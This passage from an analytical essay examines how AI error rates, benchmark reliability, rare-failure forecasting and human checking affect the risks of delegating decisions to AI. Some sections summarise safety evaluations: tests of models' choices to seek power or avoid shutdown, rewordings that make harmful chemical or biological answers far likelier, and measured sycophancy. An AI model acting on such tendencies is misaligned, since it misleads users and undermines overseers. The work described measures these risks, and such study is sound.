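Users encounter wide gaps disproportionately often because wide gaps contain more tasks. Gans compares the line to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the distance across is on the long one, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. If the system has λ known points per unit of length, the expected squared error on a randomly chosen task is 1/(3λ). A benchmark that weighted every gap equally would underestimate this by half, at 1/(6λ).

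A user who can't tell where the gaps are has to accept or reject the system for a whole class of tasks. Using it is worthwhile if its errors are expected to cost no more than the benefit it brings. Doubling λ halves the expected squared error, so the user can tolerate errors that cost twice as much. If the user delegates up to this limit, the expected loss equals the benefit however good the system becomes, so the break-even condition holds exactly, as it did for the company whose staff never erred. A user who trusted the benchmark would accept stakes twice as high as they should, and their expected loss would be twice the benefit.

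Uneven ability can also make people too cautious. Gans points out that users may avoid a system that would help with many of their tasks because they fear a rare disaster and can't tell where it might happen. Suppose the system is just good enough for a user to break even by relying on it for everything. Under his formulas, a user who could see its reliability on each task would delegate about 60% of them and get about a third of the benefit of a perfect system. A trustworthy warning of likely errors would therefore let people delegate more of the tasks the system does well and do the rest themselves. But people gain less from such warnings as the system improves, so they may have less reason to pay for them just as the stakes become highest.

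### How fast to delegate when damage may be permanent

The delegation threshold treats each decision separately, but an organisation that has rebuilt its work around a new technology may be unable to go back. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may cause a disaster, in which case some sectors that have adopted it can't give it up and suffer damage in proportion to the technology's capability.

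A sector should adopt the technology once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being trapped in a disaster. As years pass without a disaster, people come to think one is less likely, and adoption spreads to sectors where a disaster would do more damage. Perceived risk affects adoption in the same way that the error rate affects the company's choice. However, perceived risk falls only because people learn more about the technology, which does not itself become safer.

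In the numerical example, people initially see a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually happen and, if it is coming, expect it after 20 years on average. Half of the adopting sectors would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be between one and five times what a sector produces. The best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to the old one's 2% yearly growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

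It can make sense to adopt a technology more slowly when it promises faster growth. Faster growth makes a disaster more damaging, and it also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so people lose less by comparison when they wait. This result holds only if the damage would be larger than the technology's output. In sectors where the damage would be smaller, faster growth speeds up adoption.

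Expected damage rises for a long time even under the best policy. With the slower-growing technology, the model's equations imply that the perceived chance of a disaster falls from about 6.7% in year 25 to 3.3% in year 40. Over the same period, the share of sectors using the technology grows from about 14% to 78%, starting with the least dangerous, and expected damage relative to a sector's output rises more than fivefold. It begins to fall only after every sector has adopted the technology. If expected losses rise while disasters become less likely, that doesn't by itself show that people are delegating too much.

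Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too soon. In one version of the model, a firm counts only the square root of the true damage, so it treats damage of four times its output as twice its output. The equations then imply full adoption after about 31 years, when the best policy would have only about 31% of sectors using the technology. Expected damage is then about six times what it would be under the best policy. If the sectors that could do the most harm to others have the least to lose themselves, they adopt first.

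Acemoglu and Lensman write about disasters caused by misuse, but the same arithmetic applies to an honest error with permanent effects. A more serious limitation is that people in their model learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Fisher and Hanemann identified this assumption in the original argument for waiting. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest that trying the technology in a few sectors might be worthwhile, but they leave the question to later research.

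One proposal for firms that ignore part of the damage is a tax on using the technology, equal to the expected damage that the firm would not bear. A tax calculated this way on the contractor's $10 billion decision would be $399,960, and the contractor would leave the decision to its staff. A regulator that can't set a separate tax for each sector could instead bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk looks low enough.

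## What tests of AI systems show about error rates

A regulator that bars AI systems from dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough has to measure that risk, and so does a company setting its delegation threshold. Both usually start with tests. Test results are also the most direct evidence for premise 1 of the numbered argument, that error rates fall. They support it fairly well for a fixed set of ordinary tasks, but they provide much less evidence about the very low error rates that high-stakes decisions require.

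### Fewer violations but little gain in reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper by Princeton University researchers, compares 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers tested them on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The first was GAIA, from which they took 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The second was τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service with an agent that can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. Each model attempted every task five times.

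Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. This doesn't contradict premise 1, because the score excludes accuracy by design. It averages measures of consistency, predictability and robustness, which mostly affect how easily people can work around a system's errors.

The researchers calculate the consistency of outcomes from the share of runs, *p*, that succeed on each task:

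*outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks*

Two agents can each fail on 40% of attempts but differ in outcome consistency. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 40 scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task scores 0.04. If a company delegates all 100 tasks and every failure costs the same, it loses the same amount on average with either agent. But it can find out which 40 tasks the first agent fails and stop delegating them, which it can't do with the second. Outcome consistency was low for every model in the study, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.

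To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after a task how confident it was in its answer. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Discrimination is a separate ability: being more confident about right answers than wrong ones. On GAIA, it didn't noticeably improve, and in some of the newest models it got worse. On τ-bench, it generally improved, but for most models, discarding the least confident answers still raised accuracy no more than discarding answers at random.

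Errors are more likely to propagate when a system's confidence poorly distinguishes its right decisions from its wrong ones. Suppose a system errs on 10% of decisions and a company can review only a fifth of them. If the system were always least confident when it was wrong, reviewing the least confident fifth would expose every error. If its confidence carried no information about which decisions were wrong, the review would expose only a fifth of the errors. A system that reported 90% confidence every time would be perfectly calibrated, but 80% of its errors would still go through.

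Most models handled simulated faults, such as timeouts, and changes in data format well. But rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered some models' accuracy, especially on GAIA.

The clearest improvement was that agents broke rules less often. A language model read each τ-bench transcript and flagged violations such as unauthorised changes to a booking, wrong amounts and skipped identity checks. The most recent models committed far fewer violations than older ones, and most violations were of low to moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common. This is good evidence for premise 1 in routine work with explicit rules, although the model that judged the transcripts may have made mistakes.

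It is weaker evidence about expected loss. The researchers multiply the violation rate by an average severity, much as Srivastava and Sah do, but they weight low-severity violations at 0.25, medium ones at 0.5 and high ones at 1, so the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. Suppose one agent breaks a rule on 10% of tasks, always mildly, and another on 2% of tasks, always severely. Their risk scores are 0.025 and 0.02, so the second agent looks slightly safer. But if a mild violation costs $100 and a severe one $1 million, the first agent loses an average of $10 per task and the second loses $20,000.

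Converting the judge's scores to these weights also makes some violations look milder. The instructions to the judge describe exposed personal data and security problems as "high" severity, with scores of 6 to 8 out of 10, but the conversion treats any score from 5.5 to 8 as medium. Such weights may be adequate for comparing ordinary service mistakes, but they can't represent the extreme losses that make up most of the total when losses have a heavy tail. The researchers recognised part of this problem and kept safety out of the overall score, because an average could hide a 1% chance of catastrophe.

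### How long a task can a system finish?

A system's error rate on a benchmark depends on how hard the tasks are, so error rates on different benchmarks are difficult to compare. The research organisation METR partly addresses this by measuring a task's length as the time skilled people take to do it. A system's **time horizon** is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. To estimate it, METR tests the system on tasks of many lengths, in areas such as software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. It then fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses the stated rate.

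The length of task an AI system can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The gap has been wider for some later models. In February 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated web page, listed a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and an 80% horizon of 63 minutes. A company that relied on the 50% figure and delegated tasks of about 14 hours would therefore see about half of them fail, and about one in five one-hour tasks would also fail.

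METR has since corrected the 14.5-hour estimate to about 12 hours. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR measures some models long after their release and skips others, so the newest systems may have no published time horizon.

The estimates depend on which tasks METR includes. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set, it lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. The estimated doubling time of the 50% horizon for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The direction of the trend is much more certain than its exact speed, and both come from tasks that a computer can score. Ord lists other ways these tasks differ from ordinary work, such as that they involve no other agents and set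 loose limits on resources.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant during a task?

High-stakes decisions usually need success rates far above 80%, which METR does not report because they are hard to measure directly. Ord proposed a simple way to calculate them. In his model, a system has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of a skilled person's work. Statisticians call this chance, given that no failure has happened yet, the hazard rate. With a constant hazard rate, success declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. If *T* is the 50% horizon, then

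*chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/T)*

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a system that finishes a day's work half the time finishes two days' work a quarter of the time. The horizon for any success rate *p* is *T* × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5), where *T* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third as long as *T*, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth as long. Ord suggested that this pattern would arise if long tasks consisted of many steps that all had to succeed, and agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

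He withdrew the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible model, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. It can be written with one extra number, the shape *k*:

*chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−(t/T)^k)*

The hazard rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every AI model, by a statistically significant margin, and clustered around 0.6. Newer models had longer horizons but about the same *k*.

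For a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the two versions of the formula give very different horizons at high success rates.

| Success rate | Horizon with constant hazard | Horizon with shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 0.8 seconds |

The last row makes little sense if read literally, because less than a second of human work is hardly a task. Even the 99% row can't be determined from the data. METR fits a different curve, the log-logistic, which matched the data slightly better than the Weibull in Hamilton's comparison. The Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. At that ratio, the 37 seconds in the table would become about 12 minutes under the log-logistic. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more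 plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

Ord noted in his original paper that some tasks may be easier per minute than others. Attempts that go a long time without failing would then be mostly attempts at the easier tasks, so the average hazard rate would fall even if the rate within each task were constant. The falling hazard rate therefore may not mean that agents become more reliable as they proceed, and a company that delegates only one kind of task might still face a constant rate.

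As tasks get longer, people's success rate follows a different curve from that of AI systems. Hamilton estimated a *k* of about 0.37 for the people who attempted METR's tasks. If a person and an AI system have the same 50% horizon, the formula implies that on tasks a tenth of that length the person fails 26% of the time and the system 16%. On tasks ten times as long as the horizon, the person succeeds 20% of the time and the system 6%. Excess loss could therefore be negative on short tasks and positive on long ones, even with the same system and the same staff. The human estimate is less certain because it combines people of different ability, which also makes the hazard rate appear to fall.

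### Why failures per task may never fall

These horizons show how premise 1 can hold on every fixed test but not in use. Suppose users always delegate tasks as long as the system's 80% horizon. By definition, the system fails on 20% of them. Each time the horizon doubles, users delegate tasks twice as long, and the system still fails on 20% of them.

Users might behave this way for good reasons. Suppose that success on a task saves an amount proportional to the task's length, and failure loses four times that amount. Delegating is then worthwhile if the chance of success exceeds 80%, whatever the task's length. A better system changes which tasks meet this threshold, but the threshold stays at 80%. The 20% failure rate applies to the longest tasks that users delegate. The average failure rate across all delegated tasks is lower, and it also stays constant if the whole mix of tasks lengthens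 along with the horizon. If users also keep delegating all their old short tasks, the average can fall.

If horizons keep doubling every 131 days, tasks at the 80% horizon will be 6.9 times as long after a year. If the loss from a failure grows in proportion to task length, the expected loss per task will also grow 6.9 times, because the error rate at that horizon stays at 20%. But each task will contain 6.9 times as much work, so the expected loss per hour of delegated work will not change. Users who delegate the same total amount of work would see fewer, larger failures and the same total loss. The total would rise if they delegated more work, or if the loss grew faster than task length.

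Users who keep delegating the same tasks get the full benefit of better systems. For a task of length *t* much shorter than the 50% horizon *T*, the chance of failure is roughly 0.69 × (*t*/*T*)^*k*, where *k* is the shape parameter, so doubling the horizon divides the chance of failure by 2^*k*. With a constant hazard rate (*k* = 1), the error rate halves each time the horizon doubles, which is every 131 days. With *k* = 0.6, it falls by only a third at each doubling and takes about 218 days to halve.

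That difference changes how fast average severity can grow before expected loss per decision rises. The limit is a factor of 6.9 a year with a constant hazard rate, but only 3.2 with a Weibull model with a shape of 0.6. In the online version of his 2025 paper, Ord claims that cutting the hazard rate by some factor at every point in a task lengthens all horizons by the same factor, whatever the shape of the curve. This is exact only when the hazard rate is constant, and applying it to that Weibull model overestimates how fast errors become rarer.

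None of this shows how people choose what to delegate. A failed METR task may also cause no harm, since the agent may just produce code that doesn't run. But the calculation shows that the failure rate in use can stay constant while the horizon lengthens rapidly, so capability trends alone can't establish premise 1 for the decisions people delegate.

### How rare an error can testing rule out?

Suppose a system passes *n* independent tests without a single failure. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest error rate that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

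*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p ≈ 3/n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it explains the numbers of error-free trials that Srivastava calculated. An agent that passed all 130 τ-bench runs in the Princeton study would have shown only that its error rate was below about 2.3%. Showing that an error rate is below one in a million takes about three million error-free trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a company that saw one failure in those three million trials would need about 1.7 million more without an error to show that the rate is below one in a million.

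Even the figure of 2.3% is too optimistic, because the 130 runs are five attempts at each of 26 tasks. If an agent that passes a task once will always pass it, the repeats add no information, and 26 tasks without an error rule out only error rates above about 11%. The true bound lies between the two figures, and it is closer to 2.3% for an erratic agent, because repeated runs add more information about an erratic agent than about a consistent one. To learn about new situations, testers need new tasks, which cost more than repeats.

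Mistakes in a test also make low error rates hard to measure. If one in a thousand of its reference answers is wrong, a perfect system appears to fail 0.1% of the time, and testers have to check every apparent failure by hand to find out which are real. Almost half of τ-bench's original airline tasks contained errors.

Other industries set targets too strict to verify by counting failures in advance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, verifying that rate would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. Aviation standards also require flight-critical software to behave deterministically, so that engineers can reason about what it will do. Language-model agents can behave differently each time, even when testers minimize randomness, so their developers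 rely more heavily on testing samples of their behavior.

This matters more when the stakes are higher. A 2.3% bound on the error rate limits the average loss on a $50 refund to $1.15 per decision, which a company might accept, but it allows an average loss of up to $230,000 on a $10 million payment. The true average may be far smaller, but the test can't establish that it is.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

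The rule of three counts every test without a failure the same, though some may have been much more likely to fail than others. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer in one test might get a dangerous one once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the differences in risk between queries to predict failures that have not yet happened. They estimate each test query's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability, by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce one specific harmful answer.

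The riskiest query among 100,000 is usually riskier than the riskiest among 1,000. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests how fast this highest risk should grow with the number of queries. Jones and colleagues take the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, convert each probability *p* to the score −ln(−ln *p*), and plot each score against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. If the points lie near a straight line, the researchers extend it to estimate the highest risk among larger numbers of queries.

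On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 10⁻³·⁴, or 1 in 2,400, for the riskiest in 100,000. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

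Jones and colleagues tested the method on generated queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 of these queries, they predicted how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but some missed badly, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries, missed by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage a developer to release a system too early.

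The method did better when the researchers measured behaviour more directly, by sampling up to 500 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counting those that contained a key piece of harmful information. Their forecasts of the riskiest query's probability of producing that information were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether that probability would exceed one half. But sampling on this scale takes a lot of computation, and the experiment covered only 10,000 queries.

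Jones and colleagues also forecast total risk, which can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, yet a company that looked only for individually dangerous queries would find none. They tested populations up to about a thousand times larger than the sample, but a widely used model may answer billions of queries a day. Longer extrapolations assume that the straight line continues, which nobody has checked at that scale.

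These tests covered misuse and, in a separate multiple-choice experiment, choices such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, rather than honest mistakes. The method requires only a way to recognise a bad output, so it could in principle forecast wrong drug doses or misdirected payments, but its accuracy for such errors is unknown.

### Making rare failures common enough to count

Extreme-value forecasts need good estimates of very small probabilities, and ordinary sampling is a slow way to get them. If a bad answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 samples will contain none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, speed up the process with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They alter the model's internal activity to make it more likely to misbehave, sample answers from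 the altered version, and then correct for the alteration:

*estimated risk = average over samples of (probability under original model / probability under altered model) × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)*

In a simplified example, the original model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the altered model 1 time in 10. About 50 of 500 samples from the altered model will be harmful. Each is multiplied by a correction factor of 0.001, so the total is 0.05 and the average is 0.0001, the original model's true rate. The altered model must still be able to produce the same kinds of answer as the original. If it fails in completely different ways, the correction factors vary widely and the estimate becomes unreliable. Angell and colleagues therefore search for the alteration that keeps this variation small.

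Researchers tested importance sampling on five small open models with 313 harmful requests, comparing its estimates with those from ordinary sampling of 10,000 answers per request. On these and other tests, importance sampling gave matching results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Results for Llama-3.1-8B show why many samples are needed. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, choosing the likeliest word at every step, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 randomly sampled answers each.

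Angell and colleagues also measured two faults that are closer to honest mistakes, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where bad answers were rarest. The experiment was small, with two models and 20 leading questions for each fault.

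Even with a twentyfold saving from importance sampling, a test that would need three million ordinary trials still needs 150,000. The estimate covers only the different answers a model might give to one particular question, so it doesn't cover questions that nobody has thought to ask. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which most companies that buy AI services don't have. The tests covered single answers from models that don't reason at length, so the results may not carry over to agents that take hundreds of steps.

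### When real use differs from the test

Small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a rare failure. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. The probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Testing only the original wording would have made the request look almost perfectly safe.

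Many wordings together gave better predictions than one. Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to accurately predict the riskiest cases among the remaining 70%. But nearly every original request had rewordings in both groups, so the predictions were for new versions of questions they had already tested. This shows that the method can generalise across wordings of familiar questions, but it is little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

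Jones and colleagues also explicitly assume that the test queries and the later queries come from a single distribution. They acknowledge that "users may deploy models in new settings based on current capabilities", which is the change in behaviour that premise 2 describes. If companies respond to good test results by delegating larger decisions, the results help to make the test unrepresentative of later queries.

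Even a small share of unfamiliar decisions can push a system's error rate far above a strict bound set by earlier tests. Suppose three million clean trials show that a system errs on fewer than one in a million ordinary payments. The company then lets it handle a new kind of payment. These payments make up 1% of the total, and the system gets 5% of them wrong. The overall error rate is now about 1 in 2,000, or 500 times the bound. If the new payments are also the largest, as they would be if the company had raised the limit on the payments it delegates, the expected loss grows by an even larger factor.

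Developers can reduce this problem by building test sets from recent use or by releasing a system to a small group first. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a system is in use, and updating the forecast as new kinds of query arrive. This monitoring could warn a company that it is getting closer to a serious failure. But it can start only after people begin delegating the new decisions, so the company would still need to limit the stakes until it had enough data.

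## What experiments show about people checking reliable systems

A company that lacks data on a new kind of decision can have people check the system's output. But people may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. If every error that a checker overlooks does harm, then

*harmful errors per decision = error rate × miss rate*

The miss rate, which is the share of errors that the checker overlooks, serves as the propagation probability. If errors become ten times rarer and the miss rate stays at 10%, harmful errors also become ten times rarer. If the miss rate instead rises to 30%, harmful errors fall only to three-tenths of their former number. Harmful errors increase only if the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

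### Looking for something that is rarely there

Psychologists have mostly studied this effect in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find tools, with no time limit, in cluttered images somewhat like baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

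In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the test with 20 young adults, who each searched 1,400 displays of up to 18 objects. Tools appeared in 50%, 10% or 2% of the displays, and ten participants missed 10%, 19% and 31% of them respectively. The other ten, who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, missed 4%, 10% and 10%, a rise that was not statistically significant.

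Trained radiologists also missed more cancers when cancer was rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%, and the 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

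| Experiment | Share of cases with a target | Miss rate | Missed targets per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 50% → 1% | 7% → 30% | 350 → 30 |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 50% → 2% | 10% → 31% | 500 → 62 |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 50% → 2% | 4% → 10% | 200 → 20 |
| Evans and colleagues | 50% → about 1% | 12% → 30% | 600 → 30 |

In every row, people miss fewer targets in total when targets are rarer, but misses fall by a smaller factor than targets do. In the 2005 figures, a fiftyfold fall in targets cuts misses only about twelvefold. If people checking an AI system behaved the same way, stakes would have to grow only about twelvefold to cancel out a fiftyfold fall in errors. Expected loss could therefore rise even if premise 3 were false. For example, if stakes grew twentyfold while errors fell fiftyfold, expected loss would fall by 60%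 with a constant miss rate but rise by about 70% with the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues measured.

If a checker already misses 30% of errors, that rate can rise at most 3.3-fold, to 100%. A further fiftyfold fall in errors would therefore cut harmful errors at least fifteenfold.

The hospital result is the closest of these to real work, but it compares a clinic, where cancers were rare, with a laboratory, where they were common, so the setting could also explain the difference. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Fleck and Mitroff cite other work on medical images, by Gur and colleagues, in which rarity did not significantly change how accurately readers detected disease, though a later reanalysis found changes in the readers' confidence. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical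 Image Reading* also reports that even novices did not miss more targets when targets were rare, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

### Caution about raising the alarm

A person can miss a target because it is hard to distinguish from everything else, or because they want more evidence before reporting it. Psychologists call the ability to distinguish targets *sensitivity* and the amount of evidence required the *criterion*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards answering "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift was no smaller for professionals than for novices. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, since small studies tended to report the largest shifts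 and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

A stricter criterion can be sensible. Let *p* be the error rate. A checker who wants to minimise total costs should reject an output when

*likelihood of the evidence if there is an error / likelihood if there is none > (1 − p)/p × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss*

Suppose faulty outputs look on average two standard deviations more suspicious than correct ones, and suspiciousness is normally distributed within each group. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the flagging threshold that minimizes expected loss misses 16% of errors when half the outputs are faulty and 90% when 1% are. But if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold at a 1% error rate misses only 16%.

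Rarer errors and higher stakes therefore push the best criterion in opposite directions. If premise 3 held, a cost-minimising checker would become stricter, like the organisation in Srivastava and Sah's cost model. The low-prevalence effect adds to expected loss when checkers respond to rarity but not enough to the stakes. There is little evidence on how people balance the two. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the 12 regular AI users interviewed said they checked important work more closely, but some also said they checked less after repeated successes. The radiologists in the hospital study missed more cancers when they believed patients' health depended on their answers.

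### Remedies that worked, and some that didn't

Fleck and Mitroff argue that their participants often recognised a rare target but had already pressed "absent" out of habit, which is why a key for correcting the last answer helped. A company could copy the idea by holding an approved payment for a few seconds so that the reviewer can cancel it. This would help most with fast, repetitive approvals. Fleck and Mitroff doubt that hurried responses explain radiologists' misses, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute misses mostly to mind wandering, based on 60 people who searched for targets in 10% or 50% of displays. If they are right, a chance to correct the last answer would prevent fewer misses than shorter shifts or more varied work.

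Most other remedies have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven, including pairs of searchers and forced delays, and only one improved detection of rare targets. That one inserted bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, planted targets followed by feedback also reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the one people were looking for. A company that planted wrong invoice totals in an agent's work might make its reviewers better at spotting wrong totals without helping them notice a wrong supplier. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases were no better than having two people read each scan.

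Feedback can also make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "absent" in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there.

### Can rarer errors mean more missed errors?

Data from a smartphone game about airport security come closest to showing that people can miss more items in total when the items are rarer. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches by the game's players. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If those rates held at frequencies of exactly 1% and 0.15%, players checking 10,000 bags would miss the more common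 item 8 times out of 100 and the rarer one 11 times out of 15.

That calculation uses the limiting frequency for each group. The rarer items appeared less than 0.15% of the time and the more common ones more than 1%, so the actual totals may well reverse the result. It also compares different items in the same game, some of which may be harder to see, rather than the same items before and after they became rarer. None of these experiments shows that harm rises merely because errors become rarer. For harm to rise, stakes or use must also grow, or people must stop checking for some other reason.

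### Checking the work of automated systems

Visual search is a narrow model of reviewing an agent's work, which may require understanding a contract or a program. Research on automation in general is closer. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues compared degrees of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does instead of the person. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation but worse when the automation failed. Whether more automation is worthwhile depends on how often it fails and how much is lost each time.

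In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge ten historical intensive-care cases each. Participants worked without AI, with an AI-predicted chance of an emergency, with AI notes on the relevant data, or with both. They rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10, and scored well if they were more concerned about the patients who went on to have emergencies.

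AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A loss of 100% means that participants could no longer tell emergencies from other cases, and a larger loss means that they worried more about the wrong patients. Misleading predictions had this effect even on cases that nurses handled easily alone. Notes on the relevant data could have exposed a bad prediction, but they had little influence on people who also saw the prediction, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

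Based on these figures, the tool would improve average performance as long as fewer than about 30% to 40% of its predictions were of the worst kind and the rest were of the best kind. Making bad predictions rarer would therefore help. But an average weights all cases equally, and one missed emergency may matter more than many slightly better ratings. The experiment also didn't test whether nurses would trust the tool more after months of good predictions, and so catch fewer of its errors.

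Dissanayake and colleagues studied how people check an agent's work by having 36 participants each use a coding agent for six programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained a fault that made a visible test fail, and in two it contained a silent fault that passed the tests. Although the instructions warned that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code, participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent faults. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. The share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed, though practice may also have helped.

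Participants caught half of the silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests that a single good result can relax people's attention. But the sample is tiny, and a 95% confidence interval for one in 11 reaches 41%. The experiment also did not vary how often the agent erred, since everyone received faulty code in four tasks out of six. The low-prevalence effect can do the most damage where checkers miss few errors to begin with. Here 61% of silent faults already got through, so growing complacency could multiply harmful errors by at most 1.65.

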